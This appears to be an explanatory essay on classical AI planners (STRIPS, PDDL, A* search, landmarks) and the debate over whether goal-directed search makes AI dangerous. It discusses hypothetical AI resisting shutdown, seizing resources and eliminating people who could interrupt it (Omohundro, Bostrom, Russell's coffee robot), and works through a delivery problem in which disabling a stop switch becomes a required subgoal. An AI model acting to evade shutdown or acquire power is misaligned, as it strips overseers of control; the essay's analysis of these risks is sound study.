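# Classical AI planners as goal-directed search without dangerous agency

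## What does a classical planner do, and in what sense does it pursue a goal?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing and ordering actions before anyone carries them out. Its basic tool is the classical planner, a program that takes a formal description of a start state, a goal and the available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Researchers and companies have used classical planners to deliver parcels, control elevators, manufacture goods and process business documents. Logistics schedulers and chess engines are closely related programs. All of these programs have an explicit goal and do little except search for ways to reach it, yet few people consider them dangerous.

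That is a little odd, because goals and search figure heavily in the usual account of how AI could become dangerous. Takeover risk is the risk that an AI system gains power over people against their will and nobody can stop it. It is narrower than "loss of control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as AI systems coming to operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it, whether people ceded control passively or the systems undermined it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that most discussion of the subject focuses on takeover by capable, misaligned systems, but argues that people could also lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) links takeover to goals. It argues that AI systems that can outsmart humans, and that act towards goals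 at odds with human interests, may prefer a world in which they are in charge and may disempower the people trying to control them. A parcel-routing program also acts towards a goal, at least in some sense. Researchers disagree about whether plan search is dangerous in itself, and their disagreement is hard to judge without knowing what the search consists of.

### From the General Problem Solver to PDDL

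The line of classical planners begins with the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon created in 1957. They presented it at a Paris conference in June 1959, and the magazine Computers and Automation (1959) printed their paper the next month. GPS treats a problem as a set of objects and a set of operators that turn one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. The program compares the object it has with the object it needs, selects a difference between them, and looks up an operator that reduces that kind of difference. If the operator can't be applied yet, making it applicable becomes a new, smaller goal. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this method means-ends analysis and illustrated it with a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The parent needs to reduce the distance to the school, and a car can do that, but the car needs a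 battery, so the parent telephones a repair shop that has batteries. They called the program "general" because they kept this procedure separate from the subject matter, so the same code could work on logic or trigonometry once someone supplied the definitions.

The Stanford Research Institute applied the idea to Shakey, a camera-equipped robot that moved among rooms, doors and boxes. Its planner was STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described the design before the program was finished, and Fikes and Nilsson (1971) published it. An earlier system had treated planning as proving one large theorem, so it needed axioms for everything an action leaves unchanged, such as the fact that a box stays in the corner when the robot rolls across the room. Nilsson and Fikes instead gave each operator a list of statements to add and a list to delete,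 and assumed that everything else stays the same.

Their note also draws a distinction that matters a good deal for the question of danger. An operator is a description of an action, while a routine is the piece of code that makes the robot perform it. Running a routine moves the robot. Applying an operator only turns one description of the world into another, and the whole search takes place among descriptions. (Nilsson and Fikes called each such description a "world model"; later authors call it a state, and keep "world model" for whatever a planner uses to predict what actions will do.)

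By the late 1990s, planning researchers wanted to compare their programs on the same problems. A committee led by Drew McDermott wrote the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) for a 1998 competition, and it is still the standard notation. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, intended the language to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning which relations exist, which actions are possible and what those actions do. They deliberately left out advice on how to search. According to *PDDL2.1*, a page from ICAPS, the field's main conference, the 2000 competition used a subset of the language, and the 2002 competition added numerical variables and actions with durations.

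### A planning problem written out

Take a small delivery company with two trucks, two packages and three cities, A, B and C, with a road between every pair. Both trucks start in A. Package 1 is in B and package 2 is in C, and the company wants both in A. As a STRIPS problem this has four parts:

- F, a finite set of facts, such as "truck 1 is in A", each of which is true or false at any moment
- I, the initial state, which is the set of facts true at the start
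- G, the goal, which is a set of facts that must be true at the end
- O, the set of actions, where each action o has preconditions pre(o), add effects add(o) and delete effects del(o), all of them sets of facts

A state is simply the set of facts that hold in it. An action applies in a state S when S contains all its preconditions. In the notation of Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, the result is then

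Result(S, o) = (S ∪ add(o)) \ del(o).

The formula applies additions before deletions, but the order matters only if an action adds and deletes the same fact, and none of the company's actions does. A plan is a sequence of actions that can be carried out in order from I and ends in a state containing G. G contains only facts about the packages, so a plan may leave the trucks anywhere.

PDDL splits the description over two files, as Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, explain. A domain file holds the types of object, the relations and the actions; a task file holds the particular trucks and packages, the initial state and the goal. In the domain file, driving looks like this:

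```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

The names with question marks are blanks. PDDL has no separate delete list, so the delete effect appears as a "not". Grounding means filling the blanks in every possible way. Each result is a ground action, such as "drive truck 1 from A to B". Two trucks and six ordered pairs of different cities give 12 drive actions. Loading has blanks for a package, a truck and a city, so it gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 actions. Unloading gives another 12, for a total of 36 ground actions.

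The closed-world assumption rules out a trip from A to A, which the definition of "drive" does not forbid. Under this assumption, anything the description does not state as true is false. The task file lists six road connections, and "connected A A" is not one of them, so the precondition fails. Ghallab and colleagues made the closed-world assumption the default for PDDL and provided a flag, `:open-world`, for domains that need to do without it.

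Each truck can be in three places and each package in five (three cities or two trucks), so the problem has 3 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 225 states. This count uses one variable per truck or package, whose value is its position. Representing the same positions as separate true-or-false facts takes 16 entries and allows 65,536 combinations, nearly all of them impossible, such as those with a truck in two cities at once. The planner that Helmert (2011) describes in *The Fast Downward Planning System* first translates such facts into the smaller set of variables.

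### How the search finds a plan

The simplest method is forward search. The program starts from I, generates every state that one action can produce, then every state that one more action can produce, and so on until it reaches a state that contains G. At the start only four of the 36 ground actions apply, because each truck can drive to B or C and there is nothing in A to load. With only 225 states, a program can examine all of them. Larger problems need a heuristic, an estimate of the distance from a state to the goal, which the program uses to choose where to search next.

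The best-known way to use a heuristic is A*, an algorithm from the Shakey project. For each state, A* adds g, the number of actions taken so far, to h, the estimated number still needed. It always continues from the state with the lowest total. If h never overestimates, the first plan A* returns is a shortest plan.

A common way to compute h is to ignore the delete effects, so that facts only accumulate. A truck that drives from A to B is then in B and also still in A. *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014), which applies planning to business software, gives an equivalent example in which a document that has been archived is also still not archived. The altered problem is easier because no action can undo the effects of another. For the delivery company, it has a six-step solution. Truck 1 drives from A to B, drives from A to C, picks up a package in each place, and unloads both in A, where it still counts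 as being. The real problem takes seven steps because the truck also has to drive back to A.

This is how A* finds the seven-step plan, with h as the length of the shortest plan that ignores deletes:

| Latest action | g | h | g + h |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| drive truck 1 from A to B | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| load package 1 into truck 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| drive truck 1 from B to C | 3 | 4 | 7 |
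| load package 2 into truck 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| drive truck 1 from C to A | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| unload package 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| unload package 2 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The search may explore less efficient plans before it finds a solution. Taking package 1 home to A before fetching package 2 also scores 7 at first. The total rises to 8 only when a truck sets out for C, because the estimate doesn't include the second journey home until then. A* then switches to a branch that still scores 7.

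Computing h exactly is too slow for large problems, so practical planners approximate it. A planner can decide in polynomial time whether a plan that ignores deletes exists, but finding the shortest such plan is NP-hard, a result by Tom Bylander that *SAP Speaks PDDL* reports. The planner HSP adds up the estimated number of actions needed for each fact, as though it had to achieve every fact separately. Hoffmann and Nebel's planner, FF, extracts a plan from the problem without deletes and counts its steps. In their example, two goals share one precondition. HSP's method estimates four actions, while FF's estimates three, which is correct. Both methods can overestimate, so A* is not guaranteed to find a shortest plan with either.

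Many users do not need a guarantee that a plan is optimal. Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, while optimal planning requires one with the lowest total cost, which here means the fewest actions. Sending a truck to B and back and then to C and back takes eight actions, and a satisficing planner may return that plan even if a shorter one exists. FF searches greedily and does not undo steps it has committed to. If it reaches a dead end, it starts again from the beginning with a slower, complete search.

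The gap between the two kinds of planning becomes very wide as problems grow. Suppose the company expands to 10 trucks, 20 cities and 50 packages. There are now 20¹⁰ × 30⁵⁰ states, or about 7 × 10⁸⁶, which is more than any computer could list, although there are only 23,800 ground actions and the task file would still fit on a few pages. Finding some plan is easy, because one truck can fetch and deliver the packages one at a time in at most 200 actions. Finding the shortest plan is hard. In general, even deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method, though Hoffmann and Nebel point out that in almost all the benchmark domains of their day a program could in principle construct a non-optimal plan in polynomial time. Some tasks still defeat good planners. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks, some with solutions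 of more than a thousand steps, and Scorpion Maidu, a winner at the 2023 planning competition, solved 234 of them with a limit of half an hour and eight gibibytes of memory for each.

Checking a plan is far easier than finding one. A plan validator is a separate program that goes through the plan step by step, confirming that each action's preconditions hold before applying its effects, and then confirms that the goal holds at the end. The 1998 release of PDDL came with a solution checker, and the competitions later adopted a validator called VAL, which had to check more than 5,000 plans in its early days. A validator needs no information about where a plan came from, so Corrêa and colleagues could use VAL on plans written by language models. But it checks the plan only against the domain model, the hand-written list of facts and actions, so it won't catch an error in that list.

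Game engines need a different search, because an opponent answers every move. They usually use minimax. The program explores possible continuations to some depth and scores the positions where it stops. It then works back up, taking the highest score wherever it is to move and the lowest wherever the opponent is. Suppose one move allows replies that lead to scores of 3 and 9, and another allows replies that lead to 5 and 6. Minimax chooses the second move, worth 5, because a competent opponent would answer the first with the reply that leads to 3. Game-tree search returns only this single move and starts again after the opponent replies. Newell, Shaw and Simon had described chess in the terms of GPS, with positions as objects, legal moves as operators and checkmate as the goal, but they noted that no chess or checkers program at the time made essential use of subgoals.

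### What the word "goal" runs together

Newell, Shaw and Simon opened their paper by describing a problem solver that "desires some outcome". People have described planners as wanting things ever since, and they can mean at least three different things by it.

One is the goal condition, which for the delivery company is the line `(and (at package1 A) (at package2 A))` that somebody typed into the task file. The line does nothing until a program reads it. It concerns only the final state, and conditions on intermediate states, called trajectory constraints, need further notation. The validator reads the same line, and it would be strange to say that the validator has an aim.

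The planner checks whether each state it reaches in the search contains G, and the heuristic amounts to a graded version of this goal test. People call a planner goal-directed because of this test, and changing G does redirect the search and produce a different plan. But the test applies only to descriptions of states. When it succeeds, the planner prints a plan and stops, and the program runs the same way whether or not any package ever reaches A. The subgoals in GPS were even more short-lived. The program evaluated whether each one was worth achieving and likely to succeed, and rejected it if not.

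In everyday use, "goal" means something different, a lasting disposition to bring something about. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of the goal of running the Boston marathon, a mental state that steers a person towards behaviour likely to achieve it and away from behaviour that is not. Takeover scenarios need this kind of goal, because a preference for being in charge has to outlast a single computation to lead to anything. Psychologists test for such goals in animals by devaluation. They let a rat learn where the water is in a maze, then move the water. A rat that soon stops visiting the old spot was acting on a goal, while one that keeps going there was acting on habit.

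A classical planner only partly passes that test. If someone changes the destination of package 1 from A to C in the task file and runs the planner again, the new plan sends the package to C, with no habit left over from the first run. But until someone reruns the planner, no process is running that could respond to the change, and the existing plan still sends the package to A. The definition of agency in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) requires behaviour that adapts robustly, across a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. A planner can handle many kinds of task description, from parcel delivery to elevator scheduling, but it adapts to none of them until a person or another program writes the description and runs the planner.

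*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that the term describes only how well some formal model fits a system. That may be right about lasting dispositions. The argument is weaker when applied to a classical planner's goal condition and goal test, because anyone can find both by reading the code, along with the point at which the program exits.

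The harder cases are systems that contain a planner. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a simulated character run by a language model, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The software entered that goal into the character's planning module together with a summary of its memories. Over the day the character had many conversations that make little sense without the party, and the party gradually took shape. The paper treats this behaviour as part of a disposition to bring about a successful party. The goal started out as text in an input, like the line about the packages, and the surrounding cycle of memory, planning and action made it last. An engineer could build the same cycle for the delivery company by writing a program that reads the trucks' positions every few minutes, rewrites the initial state, calls the planner and sends the drivers new orders.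 Such a system would keep steering the packages towards A through breakdowns and closed roads for as long as it ran, with no change to the planner's code.

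## Why would anyone expect plan search to be dangerous, and why do others disagree?

*The Basic AI Drives* (2008) makes one of the best-known arguments that goals alone can make a machine dangerous. In it, Steve Omohundro imagined a chess-playing robot whose builder plans to switch it off if anything goes wrong. He predicted that, without careful design, the robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines, copy itself and take resources regardless of anyone's safety, though nobody had programmed it to do these things. He reasoned that a robot without power never plays chess again, so if it ranks possible futures by how much good chess they contain, it will choose actions that keep it from being switched off. Staying on is an instrumental subgoal, something the robot pursues only because it helps to reach a further goal. More time, money and computing power help with nearly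 any goal, so Omohundro expected very different systems to share the same few subgoals. Later writers call this pattern instrumental convergence.

No chess engine behaves like this. Omohundro's robot can predict that someone will reach for the switch, it can physically stop them, and its ranking of outcomes includes future games. An engine searches only the positions of a single game, and its only actions are legal moves. The argument may still be right about the robot, but it depends on these extra features as well as a goal and a search.

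### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related complaint in 2012 about the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A forum post, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reprints the relevant passage. Karnofsky pointed out that Omohundro's paper defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish "by acting in the world", which assumes the point in dispute. Plenty of clever software does not fit that definition. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes it can ask for another. Karnofsky put the chess engine Rybka in the same class and called such programs tools.

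Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step programs that share a first step, which is to calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent carries out A. The tool isn't instructed to maximise P in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick its user. If more data would help, the tool can print a recommendation to collect some. A classical planner fits the description of a tool almost exactly, with the two PDDL files as D and the printed plan as the summary.

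Some readers replied that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by adding the missing instruction, and the essayist Gwern Branwen later argued that competition would push people to do so. They have a point, because the replanning loop that sends new orders to the delivery company's drivers is a short program, and it turns a tool into an agent of sorts without changing the search. Whether a program is a tool depends mostly on what people have connected it to, which they can change quickly.

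Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, had a different objection, which was that Karnofsky's picture left out nearly everything hard. Yudkowsky considered a "planning oracle", a system that only displays plans but can do so for any question at all. It would need four parts that nobody had explained how to build:

- a grasp of what the user wants
- a model that predicts what actions will do in the real world
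- a way to select a good plan without examining every possible one
- a way to explain the plan so that the user understands it

Each of these could fail badly even if the machine has no ill will. One problem is explaining the machine's advice. If Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, recommends a pawn move and someone asks why, the true answer is a tree of billions of continuations. An oracle might recommend a DNA sequence for a cancer drug, and no human could check how the resulting protein folds. Designers could try scoring the oracle on how well users understand its predictions, but Yudkowsky borrowed a reader's example of how that might go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the oracle answers that death is certain and near. The patient then gives up and dies, which makes the prediction accurate and ends the disease at no cost.

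For the delivery company, people have supplied all four parts. They typed the goal into the task file and wrote down what driving, loading and unloading do. The selection method is A*, which Yudkowsky named as the standard technique he would try first if he had to build Google Maps. The explanation is the plan, seven lines that a dispatcher can read in under a minute. His reply is a serious objection to the idea that a general system would inherit the safety of a route finder, but it gives no reason to worry about the route finder itself.

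The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the line in roughly the same place in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He accepted that existing programs sometimes find solutions their programmers had not anticipated but still work as tools and pose no existential risk. He expected trouble only once the search methods became powerful and general enough to amount to general intelligence, and he described two forms it could take. First, the search could find a solution that meets the formal criterion but that nobody would have wanted. As a small precedent, he cited an evolutionary search for an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers. Second, trouble could arise during the search. A sophisticated enough program might begin by planning how to search, and its plan might start with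 acquiring more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt it.

Bostrom's second danger requires a program that can make plans about its own computation. A* cannot do this, because none of the states it compares includes the computer it runs on.

### Is the danger in the plans themselves?

Karnofsky's distinction assumes that a plan is safe until someone acts on it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes this in a conversation that Raemon (2022) reconstructs in the LessWrong post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* Wentworth sets agents aside and considers a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans do nothing useful. He argues that most of those that would work involve acquiring resources, because resources help with anything difficult. He also argues that most ways of acquiring resources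 are hostile to human values, because human values are complicated and take a lot of information to specify, while a strategy of gathering power takes little. An oracle that returns an effective plan will therefore probably return a hostile one, even if the oracle has no goals of its own.

Raemon makes the obvious counterargument that people could read the plans and reject the bad ones. But according to the dialogue, people may not be able to tell which plans are unfriendly, and they may have to read an enormous number before reaching a good one. Training the oracle to produce only reasonable-looking plans might make things worse, because it could then produce hostile plans that look reasonable.

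The delivery problem is small enough to test part of this. With 36 ground actions, there are 36⁷ sequences of seven actions, or about 78 billion. Exactly eight are valid plans that bring both packages to A, because either truck can make the trip, in either direction, and unload the packages in either order. That is about one sequence in ten billion, so Wentworth is right that nearly all plans fail, even in a toy problem. But all eight valid plans are harmless, and so are the failures, because every sequence consists only of driving trucks and loading or unloading packages. A larger delivery problem would make valid plans much harder to find, but it would not add anything that resembles a bid for power.

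So the rarity of good plans can't by itself make a search dangerous. The argument also requires the list of possible plans to include hostile ones, so the description of the world must be rich enough to express them. That is plausible for curing cancer. The claim that *most* effective plans would be hostile is harder to assess, because it depends on how one counts plans, and a real search does not draw from the list at random. For instance, A* returns a shortest plan, and a detour to seize resources usually adds steps. A* would return a plan with such a detour only if the direct route were longer or did not exist.

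The researcher Richard Ngo, whose debate with Yudkowsky had prompted the dialogue, replied in the comments. He suggested replacing "cure cancer" throughout with winning a chess game against a grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, taking over the USA, or taking over the galaxy. The wording of the argument works equally well for each task, yet the argument is plainly wrong about chess. Ngo was willing to grant that it was right about the galaxy, and asked where in between it starts to hold and why. A commenter replied that most programs one could imagine for any of these tasks would search through actions and evaluate the consequences. Because search is common to all the tasks, it cannot explain why some are dangerous and others are safe.

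The same commenter guessed that safety depends mostly on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated, while building a company is hard and entangled with the world. The Riemann hypothesis seemed hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. Ngo had also guessed that the argument fails for the Riemann hypothesis, but he asked why the line should fall at one level of difficulty and not at half or twice that level.

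Another commenter argued that chess programs are safe because people can describe the whole space of moves and have confined the program to it. A person who had to win at chess by any means would get a copy of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, rather than study openings, and a powerful general AI might likewise look for resources. Someone else imagined an oracle that wants its user to beat a grandmaster and advises the user to ask how the trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that the user knows about an affair and deliberately loses. Asking an AI to win a chess game is safe only if its answer has to be a chess move, because an answer in words could be a plan like this one.

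Ngo thought such replies missed his question, which was how agentic the *first* AI able to do each task would be. He wrote that a highly agentic and intelligent AI will do undesirable things with almost any task, so its misbehaviour at chess is little evidence about chess in particular. Evolution shaped humans strongly for agency and rather poorly for abstract thought, so machines might overtake people at many intellectual tasks while being much less agentic.

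### What happened with the Riemann hypothesis

One of Ngo's cases, the Riemann hypothesis, has since been settled. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. It was already a common example in this debate because Bostrom's book includes an AI that converts the solar system, including its people, into computing hardware in order to resolve it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof. His announcement, quoted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), said he had found it "working with Claude". The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*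 (2026).

Claude is Anthropic's general-purpose model, not a dedicated theorem prover, although Anthropic may have used a version with unusual mathematical strength. In August, an unreleased research version tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic said then, in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), that it did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof. Claude also did not do the work alone in November. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes him as saying Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

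On Ngo's test, the commenter's guess about isolated tasks looks right, at least for this one, because a hard problem was solved and no account of the work describes anything like Bostrom's scenario. Isolation also helped with the checking. A Lean library is code that could in principle be malicious, so the Lean and Mathlib communities ran their checkers on an inert export of the proof. People can rely on a proof checker, as they can on a plan validator, without trusting whoever produced what it checks.

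The case gives less support to the hope behind the test, which was that the first system able to do a very hard intellectual task would be a specialist. Breadth may even have made the proof possible. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search, but across many areas of mathematics at once, and finds steps of the proof in 12 of 35 fields. (Zador is not a mathematician, and software sorted the steps.) Breadth within mathematics is not the same as skill at gaining power, but a general model that can prove theorems can also do many tasks that are not isolated, so the safety of the task is only weak evidence that the system is safe.

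Yudkowsky reacted along those lines. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints remarks in which he called the hypothesis the challenge that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. The methods worried him more than the theorem. He expected them to work for anything with a definite test of success, including making AI better at making AI.

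### Does a chess engine have a goal at all?

The post *Chess bots do not have goals* disputes the common assumption in discussions of AI risk that a chess program is trying to win. A trained bot receives no reward for winning and has no information that the boards it sees come from the same game. It doesn't protest or cheat in return when its opponent makes an illegal move, and it doesn't look for more games to win or bait weak opponents into mistakes. Assuming that it is trying to win predicts its choice among legal moves very well and the rest of its behaviour badly. The post argues that many possible dispositions look like a desire to win on the board, but few of them would still look like one in the wider world. Training cannot select for those few, and if anything it selects against them, since any part of the network that modelled the wider world would not help it play chess.

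The post was aimed at *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk published by MIRI, and a MIRI employee who had worked on that text replied. The post's author suspected Yudkowsky and others of believing that enough optimization would make even a chess bot dangerous. The employee had never heard anyone at MIRI say this, and wrote that "Chess systems are safe because they're not very general", not because they lack goals. The employee judged generality by the number of possible outputs. If there are few enough, people can generate them all in advance and check whether any could do serious harm. This is easy for chess because a move goes from one square to another, so there are at most 64 × 63 = 4,032 moves, plus a few choices of piece for promoted pawns. No one can do the same for a general system that can produce any text.

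On chess engines, the two sides differ mainly over the word "goal". They agree that an engine has a criterion for good positions and that its search applies this criterion relentlessly, but that it has no lasting disposition to bring about wins. They disagree about what would happen in a wider domain. The employee expects a system as relentless as Stockfish to be very dangerous if it acted in the real world. The post's author holds that relentlessness in chess gives no reason to expect it elsewhere, and predicts that even a language model trained to play chess well would not acquire a wish to win. Neither offered an experiment to test this, and chess engines can't provide one because they only play chess.

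Counting possible outputs is also a less useful safety check for planners than for chess engines. A dispatcher can check all 36 of the delivery company's ground actions, but a planner outputs a whole plan, and harmless actions can combine into a harmful plan. Suppose the two packages contain chemicals that are safe apart and explosive together. Each drive and unloading would pass inspection, but the seven-step plan would put both packages in the same depot.

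Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned the link between optimization and danger more generally in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Section 8 argues that strong optimization can make a system safer by narrowing it, because optimizing hard for a bounded task tends to remove whatever the task does not require. The post makes the same point about wasted parts of a network. The argument fits chess engines well but Claude less well, because pressure to make Claude better at mathematics did not leave it able to do only mathematics.

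In Section 19, Drexler uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to challenge another of Bostrom's ideas, instrumental convergence. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If so, Drexler reasons, great intelligence can also serve goals with a limited scope and a deadline, and amassing power is of little use for a task that will be over in a few hours. Instrumental convergence would then come from large, open-ended goals and not from intelligence as such.

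Bostrom had already given a reason to doubt that limited goals would limit an AI's behavior. An AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips could never be completely certain that it had counted them correctly, so it might keep acquiring resources to make sure. Drexler's deadline solves part of this problem, provided the system stops when the time is up. A classical planner avoids the problem more crudely. Its goal test returns only yes or no, so once a satisficing planner gets a yes, no uncertainty remains for further work to reduce.

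### Five candidate safeguards

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that existing planners and game engines are harmless. Between them they offer, or at least imply, five explanations.

| Possible safeguard | Where it comes up | What it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed world model | Karnofsky's fixed data set; the commenter who said that people had shut chess programs inside the space of moves | Plans that use facts or actions nobody wrote down |
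| Narrow domain and outputs | The commenter who answered Ngo, on isolated tasks; the MIRI employee on small sets of outputs | Harmful actions, and answers like the Madrid advice |
| Limited search | Bostrom on methods that are not yet powerful and general | Effective but unwanted plans that are hard to find |
| No model of itself | Implied by Omohundro's robot, which must foresee someone switching it off | Resistance to shutdown and plans to gain computing power |
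| Human review | Karnofsky's second step, which displays a plan and does not execute it | Bad plans going into effect, if the reviewer recognises them |

These features usually occur together, so we can't tell from the good record of classical planners alone which of them matter. Human review is the easiest to separate from the others. Chess engines regularly play online without anyone approving their moves, and none has done anything harmful.

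## What can a planner not consider when its world model is closed?

Omohundro expected machines with very different goals to share the same few instrumental subgoals. Classical planners allow a small, exact test of this idea, because a program can often compute which subgoals a problem requires before finding a plan. Many goals do require the same subgoals. But each subgoal is a fact from the domain model, so whether a planner looks for fuel, a key or a way round an off switch depends on what somebody wrote in that model.

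### Subgoals that every plan must reach

A landmark is a fact that is true at some point in every plan for a given problem. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011) point out in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* that goals and initial facts are trivially landmarks, so the useful ones lie in between. In *The LAMA Planner*, Richter and Westphal (2014) give the example of a box that has to go to another city and can get there only by plane. In every plan, the box must be at the airport and then in the plane.

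If the delivery company had only one truck, "truck 1 in B" and "package 1 in truck 1" would both be landmarks. With two trucks, neither is a landmark, because the other truck could do the job. Only the weaker landmark "package 1 in truck 1 or in truck 2" remains. Hoffmann and colleagues found the same effect in planetary rover problems. With several rovers there were so few landmarks that they tested their method on missions with only one rover.

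Deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself, so planners use shortcuts. LAMA works backwards from the goal. For each goal fact, it finds the actions that could make the fact true for the first time and looks for preconditions they all share. Those preconditions are landmarks too, and LAMA repeats the process with them. In the one-truck problem, package 1 can arrive in A only by being unloaded from the truck, so it must first be in the truck. It can first get into the truck only in B, so the truck must go to B. Hoffmann and colleagues add a test for doubtful candidates, which removes every action that adds the candidate fact. If the problem then has no solution even when deletes are ignored, the fact is a landmark.

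LAMA counts the landmarks not yet reached and uses the total as a heuristic, alongside a version of FF's heuristic. It won the main track for satisficing planners at the 2008 planning competition. Hoffmann and colleagues had instead given the landmarks to existing planners as a series of smaller goals. On 20 delivery problems with 50 packages each, FF solved none by itself and all 20 with landmarks, although landmarks tended to make its delivery plans longer. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) applies the same idea to planners that work by random sampling.

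Some landmarks serve many goals. In the Grid benchmark, a robot needs a key of the right shape to enter a locked location, whatever its goal there. If the company's trucks had empty tanks, fuel would be a landmark for every goal that involved moving a package. Programs that guess an agent's goal from its actions have to allow for this. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) gives each landmark a uniqueness score, which is 1 divided by the number of candidate goals that share it. Refuelling would get a low score, because a driver who stops for fuel could be going almost anywhere. *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (2023) describes shared landmarks as quite common. A landmark with a low score is a convergent subgoal in Omohundro's sense, though only among the candidate goals that someone has listed.

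### A delivery problem with a stop switch

Avoiding shutdown can become a landmark in the same way as fuel. Suppose that package 2 is on a police watch list, and that loading it triggers a stop that halts all the company's trucks. The modeller adds the fact "dispatch enabled", which is true at the start, and makes it a precondition of every drive action. The other changes are these:

```
(:action load
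  :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?c - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?c) (at ?t ?c))
  :effect (and (in ?p ?t) (not (at ?p ?c))
    (when (and (on-watch-list ?p) (not (stop-disconnected)))
          (not (dispatch-enabled)))))

(:action disconnect-stop
  :effect (stop-disconnected))
```

The word "when" makes an effect conditional. Here, loading a watch-listed package deletes "dispatch enabled" unless somebody has already disconnected the stop.

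Every plan that brings package 2 to A must now disconnect the stop. The package starts in C and can leave only in a truck, so a plan has to load it in C and then drive. If the stop is still connected at that first loading, "dispatch enabled" becomes false. No action makes it true again, so no truck can drive after that. "Stop disconnected" must therefore be true before the loading, and only the action "disconnect stop" makes it true. The shortest plan now has eight steps instead of seven, and there are 24 plans of that length.

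If the modeller leaves out the disconnect action, the problem has no solution and the planner reports failure. (Every fact then counts as a landmark, as Hoffmann and colleagues note, because any statement about "every plan" is true when there are no plans.)

The planner's code has not changed, and the program has no drive to survive. If the goal mentions only package 1, an optimal planner does not disconnect the stop, since that would waste a step. But of the nine goals that assign each package to one of the three cities, six require package 2 to leave C, and all six share the landmark "stop disconnected". The original problem looked harmless in this respect only because the modeller had not included a stop or a way to disable it.

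The usual shortcuts would miss this landmark. Hoffmann and colleagues' test ignores deletes, so it treats "dispatch enabled" as permanently true and doesn't identify disconnecting the stop as necessary. LAMA's method misses the landmark too, because "stop disconnected" is not a precondition of any action. *Relevance Score* (2024) explains that ignoring deletes loses information, but landmark methods often do so because keeping that information can make problems exponentially larger. A search still finds the plan. If A* tries loading package 2 with the stop connected, it reaches a state from which even the problem without deletes is unsolvable, and it abandons that branch. An inspector who used a standard tool to list a planner's subgoals could therefore miss the most important one, even though the planner would find it during search. For a problem this small, the inspector can check exactly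 whether disconnecting the stop is necessary by removing the disconnect action and searching every state.

### Russell's coffee robot

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has used a similar example to argue that machines need no survival instinct to resist shutdown. It appears in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a record of an online argument from about 2019. Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written that intelligence does not produce a drive for domination. Russell replied with a toy problem in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best policy is to press the button, although nobody gave it hatred or a desire for power.

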